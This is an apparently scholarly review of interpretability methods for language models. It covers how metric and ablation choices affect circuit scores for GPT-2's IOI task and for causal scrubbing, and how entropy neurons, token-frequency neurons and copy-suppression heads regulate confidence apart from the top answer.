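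Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these heads already oppose the Name Movers in the intact model, and that ablation removes what they were opposing rather than activating them. "Backup" is therefore a misleading name for some of them, and the model's ordinary logit difference is the net effect of heads that raise it and heads that lower it. An explanation that lists only the heads favouring "Mary" can get the name right without explaining why the logit difference is 3.56 and not much larger.

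### Two names or the whole vocabulary

GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the other one 99.3% of the time and gives it an average probability of 49%. Both figures describe the full model, and none of the three criteria compares the circuit's probabilities with the model's. A circuit that exactly reproduced a logit gap of 3.56 between the two names could give "Mary" any probability up to 97%, depending on how much probability went to other tokens.

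The two measures also fell by very different amounts when Wang and colleagues added a sentence mentioning the right name a second time, so that both names were repeated. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, which cut the odds of the right name over the wrong one by a factor of about ten. The right name's average probability fell by only about a quarter, from 49% to 36%.

Accuracy is also lower when the right name is compared with the whole vocabulary instead of just the wrong name, as Mueller and colleagues' figure of 92% suggested. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) reports both measures for GPT-2 small on the same set of IOI sentences. The right name beat the wrong one about 99% of the time, but it was the model's top prediction about 91% of the time.

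*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports a lower accuracy, 79.7% (239 of 300). The model generated three tokens, each time choosing the most likely token from the whole vocabulary, and an answer counted as correct if its first word was the right name. Four more random draws of the sentences gave higher accuracies, up to 85.7%. Wang and colleagues gave no accuracy over the whole vocabulary, although the paper describes 79.7% as within the range they reported.

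Most of the failures came from prompts in which the object was "the keys", where the model failed on 42 of 45. On the other 255 prompts it succeeded 93% of the time, in line with the other two whole-vocabulary figures. The scoring counts both the wrong name and a word such as "the" as failures. Since the model so rarely ranks the wrong name above the right one, most of the failures probably involve some other word, and a score that compared only the two names would count those as successes.

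Researchers still use both conventions. *Certified Circuits* (2026) counts an IOI answer as correct only if it is the model's top token overall. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) only requires the model to rank the right name above the other one. By that looser standard, copying the activity of three heads from a sentence with the opposite answer reversed the model's choice of name at least 90% of the time, while copying two heads never did so more than 47% of the time. Makou and colleagues report several scores, including the average probability of the correct token and whether it is among the circuit's top one, five or ten tokens.

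### Parts that kept running

Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers and layer normalisations running in the circuit, but they checked how much the MLPs mattered to the full model. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all eleven together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the model on average favoured the wrong name. The circuit's 87% therefore probably depends on MLP layers that the three-step procedure leaves out. In path patching, they also counted later MLPs as part of a head's direct route to the logits, so a head's measured effect includes what those MLPs do with its output.

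It is reasonable to infer that some of the mechanisms that set GPT-2 small's confidence are in these parts and keep working when the circuit runs "alone", though Wang and colleagues did not test this. If so, the circuit could produce roughly the right probabilities even if the 26 heads don't explain them.

The final layer normalisation is one possible cause of the shortfall, because its divisor rescales all the logits in much the same way as a temperature. The logit difference changes with that scale, but it can't be used to tell whether the scale is the cause. A circuit with exactly the model's logits would recover 87% of the logit difference if run at a temperature of 1.15, and a circuit at the right temperature could get the same score if its Name Movers were a little too weak.

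Some evidence suggests that these parts respond to ablation. Rushing and Nanda, whom Ahmad and colleagues cite, attributed some of the compensation after an ablation to layer normalisation and some to MLP neurons. But when Ahmad and colleagues checked four larger models on a true-or-false task, layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. The inference could also fail for the simpler reason that ablating the outside heads changes the MLPs' inputs, so the MLPs may keep running without producing the same confidence.

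### How the ablation affects the score

The 87% also depends on how researchers ablate the heads outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues replaced head outputs with averages computed from about seven sentences per template, and they also ablated the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't include them. Miller and colleagues remeasured the same circuit under other reasonable choices.

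| Choice | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activity from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate outside heads at every position and leave the circuit's heads intact | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences that mention the subject first | Higher |
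| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Miller and colleagues were most concerned about the test that ablates connections and respects token positions, because it best represents what Wang and colleagues claimed. Its median was well above 100%, so the circuit produced a larger logit difference between the two names than the model did. Under the original ablation the circuit's difference was smaller than the model's, so even the direction of the circuit's error depends on the ablation. Conmy and colleagues, using a single template and their own implementation of the circuit, measured a logit difference of 3.24 for the circuit and 4.11 for the model, a score of 79%.

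The scores also vary widely between sentences, which the averages don't show. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the sentences could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme values can occur when the model's own logit difference on a sentence is close to zero, since the percentage divides by it. But the spread in the middle half is too wide for a few such cases to explain. On many sentences the circuit's preference between the names is much stronger or weaker than the model's, and these errors partly cancel in the mean.

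Miller and colleagues argue that no ablation method is neutral, because the choice of method helps define the task. They recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name next, and mean ablation to those who want only the mechanism that determines which name. Wang and colleagues' averages could supply the circuit with part of the first mechanism's output, which has a large effect on whether "Mary" gets 49% or 90%.

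## What does the loss recovered in causal scrubbing test?

Wang and colleagues' scores for the IOI circuit depend only on the logits of two names. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a test that usually measures cross-entropy loss instead, which makes it sensitive to the model's confidence. But the test compares only average losses, so errors on different inputs can cancel.

### How causal scrubbing works

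Most ablation tests measure which components matter. Causal scrubbing also tests claims about what each component computes. A hypothesis consists of the model's graph of components, a smaller graph whose nodes are features a person can understand, and a map from each node of the smaller graph to a component of the model.

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), an earlier draft of the same work, uses a toy model that takes three numbers as input. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D combines their results, and C doesn't matter. If this is right, replacing A's activity on the input (8, 0, 4) with its activity on (5, 6, 7) should not hurt the model's performance, because 8 and 5 are both above 3. Replacing C's activity on any input with its activity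 on any other should not hurt performance either.

The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at once:

1. Draw a reference input and note its correct label.
2. Start at the output. For each component feeding into it that the hypothesis names, draw another input at random from those that share the reference input's value of the named feature.
3. For the components that the hypothesis leaves out, draw one input from the whole dataset and use their activity on that.
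4. Work backwards through the named components in the same way until reaching the model's input.
5. Compute the loss of the resulting prediction on the reference input's label, and average over many reference inputs.

A component can affect the output by several routes, so causal scrubbing gives each route its own copy of the input. In one of Redwood's experiments, a single prediction combined activity from up to 51 inputs.

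Causal scrubbing checks whether the scrubbed and intact models do equally well on average, not whether they agree on any particular input. The reference input supplies the label and the values of the features, but the score doesn't use the intact model's output on that input.

### The baseline for the percentage

Redwood's researchers convert the scrubbed loss to a percentage:

loss recovered = 100% × (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

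L_model is the intact model's average loss and L_scrubbed is the scrubbed model's. L_shuffled is the intact model's loss after the researchers shuffle the correct labels among the inputs, so each prediction is scored against a random label.

This baseline is worse than a calibrated guess with no information about the input. Let π be the frequencies of the labels and q any prediction that is unrelated to the label it meets. The expected loss is then

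H(π) + KL(π ‖ q)

where H(π), the entropy of the labels, is the loss from always stating their true frequencies. The second term is zero for a guess that does exactly that, and large for a prediction that puts nearly all its probability on one label. Shuffling makes the model's predictions uninformative but leaves them as confident as before.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and always answers correctly with 99% confidence. Its shuffled loss is 2.31, and a constant guess of 50% has a loss of 0.69, so by the formula the constant guess recovers 70% of the loss. If the model's confidence were 99.99%, the shuffled loss would be 4.61 and the same guess would recover 85%. The model gives the same answers in both cases, so what a given percentage means depends on the model's confidence.

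The *Causal scrubbing* appendix defends the baseline on the grounds that the aim is to explain why the model makes the guesses it makes. Someone with no explanation could propose that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and scrubbing under that hypothesis gives exactly the shuffled loss. The appendix uses the percentage to compare hypotheses, but warns that it can be negative or above 100% and is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

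### The parenthesis checker

Redwood's researchers tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer, with three layers of two attention heads each, that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. They hypothesised that two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, and that a third checks that every opening parenthesis is later closed. They added claims about where these heads get their information, and tested all of these claims on random strings, 26% of them balanced.

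The table adds a constant guess, which ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26%.

| Prediction | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Scrubbed: what the three heads check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Scrubbed: the same, plus how the two counting heads get their input | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Scrubbed: the same, plus how the third head gets its input | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
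| Scrubbed: all these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Intact model with shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The full hypothesis recovers 72% of the loss, but a constant guess would recover 87%, with less than half the loss. The shuffled baseline has a loss of 4.30, which is so high because the model is extremely confident. Shuffled labels differ from the model's answers about 38% of the time, so this loss means that the model typically gives the label it doesn't predict a probability of around 1 in 70,000.

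High percentages were also easy to get on this task. According to the hypothesis, the two counting heads depend on the output of one earlier head. When the researchers replaced that output with its value on a random string, the score fell only from 88% to 84%. They reasonably treated the drop as evidence that the earlier head matters, but a score of 84% doesn't show that an explanation is mostly right.

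The full hypothesis gets 82% of answers right, compared with 74% for the constant guess. Its loss is still worse because the scrubbed model is badly overconfident. If nearly all the loss came from the 18% of strings the model got wrong, it typically gave the right label a probability of about 1 in 900 on those strings.

The researchers acknowledged after publication that they should have included the constant guess, but they still considered the result meaningful because scrubbing preserves the usual variation in the model's activity and because the model is so confident that every error adds a lot to the loss. They expected an affine refit of the scrubbed model's outputs to do much better than the constant guess. An affine refit multiplies the log-probability by one fitted number, which works much like a temperature, and adds another, which can correct a bias towards one label. An early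 version of the hypothesis showed such a bias, with a scrubbed loss of 0.25 on unbalanced strings and 1.31 on balanced ones.

They are probably right about the refit. Keeping all the scrubbed model's answers but replacing its probabilities with a flat 82% on whichever answer it chose would give a loss of 0.47, lower than the constant's 0.573. The loss recovered would rise from 72% to 89%. A refit that used the scrubbed model's own probabilities might lower the loss further.

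But anyone who defends the hypothesis this way concedes that, as tested, it gets the confidence wrong. The refit would take its two numbers from the true labels, not from the hypothesis about the model. It would also make the scrubbed model's probabilities less like the intact model's, which are close to 0 or 1 for nearly every string rather than a flat 82%. The score would still improve by 17 percentage points, because the new probabilities would suit the scrubbed model's errors.

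### The argument from noise

*Causal scrubbing* chooses to compare average losses rather than full distributions. Its appendix argues that if noise partly drives a model's behaviour, matching the full distribution requires explaining the noise. Researchers would even have to explain the behaviour of a randomly initialised model, which does nothing interesting.

The argument is strongest for models that store several features in the same neuron, so that the features interfere with each other. In the appendix's example, one neuron represents two variables. The scrubbed model takes the interference from a random other input, so its errors occur on different inputs than the original model's but add about as much to the loss on average. This seems right, because a good explanation can say that the model tolerates interference without predicting every error.

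However, the "full distribution" in this argument is the spread of the score across inputs, not a language model's output distribution on a single prompt. GPT-2 small's average of 49% on the right name isn't noise in the researchers' sense, because the model computes the same probabilities each time it sees the same prompt. Some of the variation between prompts also has a clear cause. For example, the extra sentence repeating the subject raised this average. The argument justifies ignoring unpredictable variation between prompts, but not the general level of a model's confidence or changes in it that have a cause.

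Even the randomly initialised model is less of a problem than it sounds, because such a model typically gives every token a similar probability. If its logits vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL divergence between its output and a uniform distribution is about 0.005 nats, so "all tokens are about equally likely" is a nearly complete account of its output. Larger noise in the logits would increase the divergence, and the researchers' objection would then be reasonable.

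Chan and colleagues' second reason is that matching a model's full input-output behaviour doesn't show that claims about its internals are correct. That is true, but it applies at least as much to matching the average loss, which is a weaker condition on the same outputs.

### Errors that cancel

Averaging the loss over inputs can hide changes in the model's output on individual inputs. For example, under the trivial hypothesis that the output depends only on which label is correct, the researcher can swap the model's output on one input for its output on any other with the same label. These swaps only redistribute the outputs among inputs with that label, so the average loss stays exactly the same and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

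Suppose the model is always right on a two-answer task, with 90% confidence on half the inputs for each label and 60% on the other half. After the swaps, its confidence on an input is unrelated to its original confidence on that input. The average loss is still 0.31 and every answer is still right, but the mean KL divergence from the intact model is 0.13 nats. A hypothesis that explained why the model is more confident on some inputs would therefore recover no more loss than one that didn't.

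The two models' answers can differ in the same way. If the original model is right on 90% of inputs for each label, the scrubbed model is too, but its errors occur on different inputs, so the two give the same answer only 82% of the time.

A reader of the appendix made a similar objection with a regression example. A network has learned to compute sin(x), but the correct value is always zero in the evaluation data. A scrubbed model that computes cos(x) has the same mean squared error, 0.5 over a full cycle, so it recovers all of the loss, even though the mean squared difference between the two models' outputs is 1. The reader suggested favouring hypotheses whose scrubbed models have both low loss and outputs close to the original model's.

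One of the researchers replied that the choice of score is up to the person testing the hypothesis. Someone who wants to know why the network computes sin(x) should measure its distance from sin(x). Someone who instead measures squared error on the zero data is asking why the network does as badly as it does, and cos(x) does equally badly. The researcher added that an explanation can also match a network's outputs while omitting parts of it. For example, an explanation with a single sin(x) perfectly matches a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), but it omits two components that cancel.

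The reply is fair, so the limitation comes from the usual choice of score, not from the swaps. Someone interested in the model's confidence could run causal scrubbing with the KL divergence between the intact model's output on the reference input and the scrubbed output. The researchers objected that people rarely care about distance from the original outputs, but that distance does matter to someone asking whether an explanation accounts for a model's probabilities.

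### Mistakes that raise the score

A wrong hypothesis can also make the model look better than it is. Redwood Research identifies one cause as heads that suppress the right answer, like the Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit. These heads only do harm on prompts where the rest of the circuit is right, so a hypothesis that leaves them out can overestimate how much the rest contributes. When the score is average loss, the resulting extra confidence can offset another omission and hide it.

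The appendix includes a constructed case in which the hypothesis is wrong about when the model is unsure. The task is to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model cannot compute. On easy questions, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard questions, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" always scores 0. The model does best by guessing on easy questions, which earns 0.5 points on average, and saying "I don't know" on hard ones.

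Now suppose someone falsely claims that the model gives the correct answer on hard questions. For each hard question, causal scrubbing selects inputs on which the model, according to the claim, gives the same answer. Half of these are other hard questions, on which the model says "I don't know". The other half are easy questions on which the model's guess is the bit that correctly answers the hard question. The scrubbed model therefore answers hard questions correctly half the time, where the real model says "I don't know", and averages 5 points on them. Its average on easy questions falls to 0.25, but its overall average is 2.6, about ten times the real model's 0.25.

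The parenthesis checker is a milder, real example. The researchers split the third head's input into several parts and drew each part from a different string, which raised the loss recovered from 77% to 84%. They concluded that the improvement was illegitimate because some strings contained signals that would have pushed the model towards "unbalanced", and mixing parts from several strings diluted those signals. They suggested letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis, such as a requirement to draw certain parts from the same string, to see whether the score changes. They hadn't worked out how to do this in every case.

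### When a high score says something about confidence

One of causal scrubbing's developers later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the percentage of loss recovered. They would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it had recovered 95%, but the actual scores were lower. On a small language model that repeats sequences from earlier in the text, for example, a first hypothesis recovered 35% of the loss and a refined one recovered 86%.

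The loss is easier to interpret than the percentage. Whenever the top answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that string is at least 0.69. The share of wrong answers therefore can't exceed the scrubbed model's average loss divided by 0.69. For the parenthesis checker, a score of 95% would mean a loss of about 0.22, so we could be sure only that at least 69% of the answers were right. A score of 100% would mean a loss of 0.0003, so at most 0.04% of the answers could be wrong. The scrubbed model would also have to be confident, like the intact one, giving the right label nearly all the probability on almost every string.

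That guarantee depends on the intact model being almost perfect, and most language models give the right next token a probability well below 100%. If a model gives the right token a probability of 50% on every prompt, its average loss is 0.69. A scrubbed model that gives the right token 100% on half the prompts and 25% on the rest has the same average loss. It therefore recovers 100% of the loss, even though its probability for the right token differs from the intact model's on every prompt and its top answer may be wrong on half of them.

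## Which parts of a language model set its confidence rather than its answer?

Removing certain components from a language model changes its confidence but hardly ever its top answer. The clearest examples are entropy neurons, which act through the final layer normalisation. Token-frequency neurons and copy-suppression heads also affect confidence, but by raising or lowering the logits of particular tokens, so they can change the answer more easily.

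### Entropy neurons

In 2023, Katz and Belinkov noticed a few odd neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer. Gurnee and colleagues later named them entropy neurons. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is, and is zero when one token has all the probability. These neurons add unusually long vectors to the residual stream, yet the vectors hardly favour any token over any other. Training penalises large weights, so the long vectors must reduce the loss somehow.

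Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. To find the neurons, they compared each final-layer neuron's output vector, w, with the vector u_t that the unembedding matrix uses to compute the logit of token t:

LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of (u_t · w) / (‖u_t‖ ‖w‖)

A neuron with a very low LogitVar adds roughly the same amount to every logit, which barely changes the softmax output. In GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues selected six neurons with a very low LogitVar and a long output vector.

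A singular value decomposition of GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix ranks directions in the model's 768-dimensional residual stream by how strongly they directly affect the logits. This effect drops to nearly zero around the 755th direction. Stolfo and colleagues call the remaining dozen or so directions the effective null space, and nearly all of the entropy neurons' output lies in it.

This output can still affect the logits through the final layer normalisation, which divides the stream by its standard deviation. A long vector in the null space increases that standard deviation, so the division shrinks everything else in the stream, including the parts that determine the logits. The effect is much like that of a higher temperature.

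### A toy calculation

Take a residual stream with only four numbers, (1, −1, 1, −1), whose mean is 0 and standard deviation is 1. Suppose the unembedding matrix responds only to this pattern and gives "Mary" a logit of 2, "the" 1, "a" 0 and "John" −1.

An entropy neuron now adds 1.73 × (1, 1, −1, −1). This pattern is at right angles to the first, so it adds nothing to the matrix's output. The sum is (2.73, 0.73, −0.73, −2.73), which has a standard deviation of 2. Layer normalisation divides by 2 instead of 1, which halves every logit.

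| Token | Logit without the neuron | Logit with it | Change in loss if this token is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 2 (64%) | 1 (46%) | +0.35 |
| the | 1 (24%) | 0.5 (28%) | −0.15 |
| a | 0 (9%) | 0 (17%) | −0.65 |
| John | −1 (3%) | −0.5 (10%) | −1.15 |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.95 to 1.25 nats. The neuron raises the loss slightly when the top answer is right and lowers it by more when an unlikely token is right. It can lower the average loss only if the model would otherwise be overconfident.

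### How much of the effect goes through layer normalisation

Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by fixing one neuron at a time at its average activity, using 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in loss twice:

total effect = average of |loss − loss with the neuron ablated|

direct effect = the same, but with layer normalisation's divisor held at its original value

The share of the effect that goes through the divisor is then 1 − direct/total. In the toy example, suppose "Mary" is correct and the neuron's average activity is zero. The total effect is 0.35. The direct effect is zero, because holding the divisor at 2 leaves every logit unchanged, so the share is 100%.

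The two effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but the direct effect was much smaller for the six entropy neurons. The share was about 80% in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, where most of the effect of the so-called entropy neurons must come from somewhere else.

Differences in training may explain some of this variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in dropout, which randomly switches off activity during training. The version trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space.

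### Neuron 11.2378

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small is neuron 2,378 in layer 11, the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues clipped its activity, resetting it to the average whenever it went higher. This slightly reduced the loss on tokens the model predicted correctly, but greatly increased it on some tokens where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss from this error.

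The neuron has its largest measured effect on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100-token passages, each repeated once. In the second copy, the model can predict each token by looking up what followed it the first time, so its loss and entropy fall. Clipping the neuron's activation to its average from the first copy cut this already low entropy by up to a further 70%. In natural text with a repeated six-token phrase, the reduction was at most 20%.

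Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, drive the neuron. When the researchers forced the most important induction head to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activity on repeated text fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activity fell only to about 8. That average still indicates that the text is repeating, but not which token comes next. So the neuron responds mainly to the repetition itself, which is good evidence that it regulates confidence separately from the choice of token.

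Not all entropy neurons reduce confidence. Clipping two others, 11.584 and 11.2123, slightly raised the entropy on repeated text.

### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

If entropy neurons work through the divisor, fixing the divisor should disable them. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor in every layer normalisation of the GPT-2 models with a constant, one at a time, and fine-tuned the models along the way. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium then no longer affected the loss.

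The altered GPT-2 medium was also more confident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) On text like its training data, its loss was only 0.025 higher than that of a model fine-tuned the same way with normal layer normalisation.

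On another dataset, the altered GPT-2 XL had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but its mean loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high mean to extreme overconfidence on a handful of sequences.

The researchers doubt that disabled entropy neurons account for all of the extra confidence, since the other layers also lost their normalisation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of how entropy neurons work, but weaker evidence of how much a normal model's calibration depends on them.

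### Token-frequency neurons

A model with no useful information about the next token would do best to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found that when Pythia 410M is less confident, its output tends to be closer to these frequencies. They also found neurons that move the output towards or away from these frequencies, and named them token-frequency neurons.

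Such a neuron adds an amount to each logit that depends on the logarithm of the token's frequency, f_t:

new logit of t = old logit of t + a × log f_t

Token frequency neurons add a multiple a of each token's log frequency to its logit, so the softmax multiplies the token's weight by its frequency f_t raised to the power a. A positive a favours common tokens and a negative a favours rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues identified these neurons by ablating them while holding the logits fixed along the frequency direction. For the clearest cases in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B, holding the logits fixed this way removed about 60% of the ablation's effect on the loss.

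Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens. Yet on ordinary text, its activity moves the model's output distribution closer to the overall token frequencies and lowers the model's confidence. Stolfo and colleagues infer that without this neuron, the model would predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

On repeated text, the same neuron raises confidence, probably because the token to be copied is often rarer than its competitors, so suppressing common tokens raises its probability. A token-frequency neuron's effect on confidence therefore depends on which tokens score highest, whereas a larger divisor shrinks all the gaps between scores by the same factor.

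### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7, an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small and one of the two Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit. They found that it has much the same effect across ordinary text. For example, take the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict "love", a word that has already appeared.
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
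3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The head's weights support this account. In a simplified setting, for 96% of the vocabulary, the head attends most to the token the model is predicting. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that fall most.

To measure how much of the head's effect this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered the logits of those tokens. They then computed

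effect explained = 1 − KL(model ‖ reduced head) / KL(model ‖ ablated head)

averaging each KL divergence over ordinary text. The result was 76.9%, for the head's direct effect on the logits.

Other scores gave different results for the same reduced head. Copy suppression explained 82% of the head's effect on average loss, but only 45% when the researchers used the absolute change in loss on each token. L10H7 increases loss almost as often as it reduces it, so much of its effect cancels in the average. The 76.9% also needs to be compared with a baseline, because parts of the same procedure recovered more than 50% for many heads that don't perform copy suppression. A stricter test, which computed the head's attention only from the model's current predictions, recovered 25%, or 61% after adjustments.

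Most heads make GPT-2 small more overconfident, but L10H7 reduces its overconfidence more than any other head. McDougall and colleagues write in one sentence that the model becomes underconfident when the head's effect is removed, but this contradicts their measurement and may be a slip. The head may have developed to correct naive copying, with better calibration as a side effect, and the researchers don't conclude that it exists to improve calibration.

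### Which of them can change the top answer?

Copy suppression can change the answer whenever a repeated token is narrowly ahead. But McDougall and colleagues report that the negative heads don't change the model's top prediction on IOI prompts.

Token-frequency neurons can also change the top answer. If "the" is a thousand times as common as "Mary", a neuron with a = 0.2 raises the logit of "the" by 1.4 relative to "Mary", which would overturn the lead of 1 that "Mary" has in the toy model.

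Changing only the divisor comes closest to leaving every answer unchanged. In LLaMA models, it can't reorder the tokens. In GPT-2 it can, because layer normalisation's learned shift adds an amount to each token's logit that doesn't depend on the divisor. Suppose one token's logit of 2.0 comes entirely from the residual stream, while another's logit of 1.8 is 1.0 from the stream plus a fixed 0.8. Doubling the divisor changes them to 1.0 and 1.3, so the second token now has the higher logit. In any model, entropy neurons can also reorder tokens through any part of their output that lies outside the null space.

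In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. Each of their prompts contains a false statement followed by an incomplete sentence about the same fact, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They recorded whether the model's most likely continuation repeated the false statement, matched what the model had learned in training, or did neither. Then they fixed a small set of entropy neurons at their average activity.

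| Model | Prompts on which the type of answer changed |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% |

In one case, the prompt included the claim that Kentucky's official language was Japanese, but Phi-1.5 still answered "English". With the entropy neurons ablated, it answered "Japanese". The true rate of changed answers is probably somewhat higher than the rate in the table, because the table leaves out switches between two answers of the same type.

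These changes are rare, but in GPT-2 small, Llama 3 8B and Phi-1.5 they were more common than with at least about 98% of random sets of the same number of neurons. The evidence for the other two models was weaker.

Entropy neurons leave the answer unchanged only while their activity stays in its usual range. When Tighidet and colleagues set the entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B to unusually high values, the type of answer changed on 99.5% of prompts. This is probably because the small part of the neurons' output outside the null space grows with their activity until it outweighs the differences between the logits. These neurons also lack the long output vectors required by the original definition, so a search for long vectors would miss them.

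### Do the answer and the confidence share components?

Entropy neurons suggest that language models have a separate mechanism for confidence, but broader tests have found a lot of overlap between the parts that set confidence and the parts that produce the answer. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested for this overlap in *SCIURus*, using eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 13 billion parameters and mostly factual questions. They measured confidence with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's last-layer activity to predict how likely the model is to answer correctly.

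Researchers switched off an attention or MLP layer and recorded the changes in the model's accuracy and the probe's output. The two changes were correlated more than chance would predict in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but often only loosely, with a median R² of 0.33. In a second experiment, they erased the subject of a question and restored the model's original activity at one layer and token position at a time. The effect on the probe predicted the effect on the answer well, with an R² above 0.6 in most cases. They concluded that the components responsible for answers and confidence were "largely, albeit not entirely, the same".

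These results don't conflict with the evidence for entropy neurons, because an experiment that switches off whole layers would not detect a dozen specialised neurons in a layer of several thousand. Teplica and colleagues also chose the probe to avoid relying on token probabilities, so the results don't directly show which parts of the model set confidence in the output distribution.

In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied models answering questions from documents in the prompt. They ablated the five strongest induction heads on questions that the model had answered correctly by drawing on the text. The right answer became less likely and the entropy rose, so these heads support both the answer and the model's confidence in it. But the ablation also made the entropy neurons less active, and directly ablating those neurons lowered the entropy. The induction heads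 therefore raise confidence by promoting the answer and partly counteract this by activating entropy neurons. The answer and the model's confidence share components in the middle of the network, while a few neurons near the output mainly affect confidence.

This arrangement also makes entropy a poor sign of made-up answers, because an answer copied correctly from a document can still have high entropy. Kuleshova and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads were. On one set of questions, this improved the separation of made-up answers from supported ones in Llama 2 7B from 0.65 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

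The role of entropy neurons is less clear after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected ten entropy neurons in each model and found that most were the same before and after this stage, with similar output weights. It concludes that these neurons can't explain why a model's confidence differs before and after post-training. That conclusion is too strong if it depends only on this comparison, because the same neurons could be more or less active after post-training.

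### Confidence that a model states in words

Several papers from 2026 study the confidence a model states when asked how sure it is, which is different from how concentrated its output distribution is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes one way the two could be connected. In this "first-order" account, borrowed from neuroscience, stated confidence is a readout of the same token probabilities that determined the answer.

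Other results suggest that a model's stated confidence is at least partly separate from its internal information about its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear predictors on the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B. They predicted both its stated confidence (R² of 0.85) and its actual accuracy (R² of 0.55), but the corresponding directions in the model's activity were roughly at right angles. The model can therefore have fairly good internal information about its accuracy and still state a badly calibrated confidence.

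*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a similar result in Gemma 3 27B. Activity just before the answer predicted both stated and calibrated confidence, and it explained a good deal of the variation in each measure that the other measure did not. The same activity predicted whether the answer was correct only slightly better than chance.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a compact circuit that inflates stated confidence. Intervening on this circuit substantially improved calibration, which is better evidence that the circuit causes overconfidence than a linear predictor can provide.

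When a model states its confidence in an answer as "90%", "90%" is its top answer to a new question. A test that checks only the top answer can therefore evaluate an explanation of that stated confidence, but it doesn't test the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers to the original question.

### How much credit each score gives them

The table shows what happens to three kinds of score when a researcher removes each component.

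| Component removed | Top answer | Logit difference between two names | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy neuron | Almost never changes | Changes with the scale of the logits | Rises |
| Token-frequency neuron | Can change if the leading tokens differ in frequency | Hardly changes if the names are equally common | Rises |
| L10H7 | Doesn't change on typical IOI prompts, but can elsewhere | Rises on IOI | Rises |

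In the toy calculation, removing the entropy neuron raises the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 1.5 to 3 and produces a KL divergence of 0.11 nats, but agreement with the model's top answer stays at 100%. A search that removes every component whose absence doesn't reduce agreement would therefore drop the neuron, however strict its threshold.

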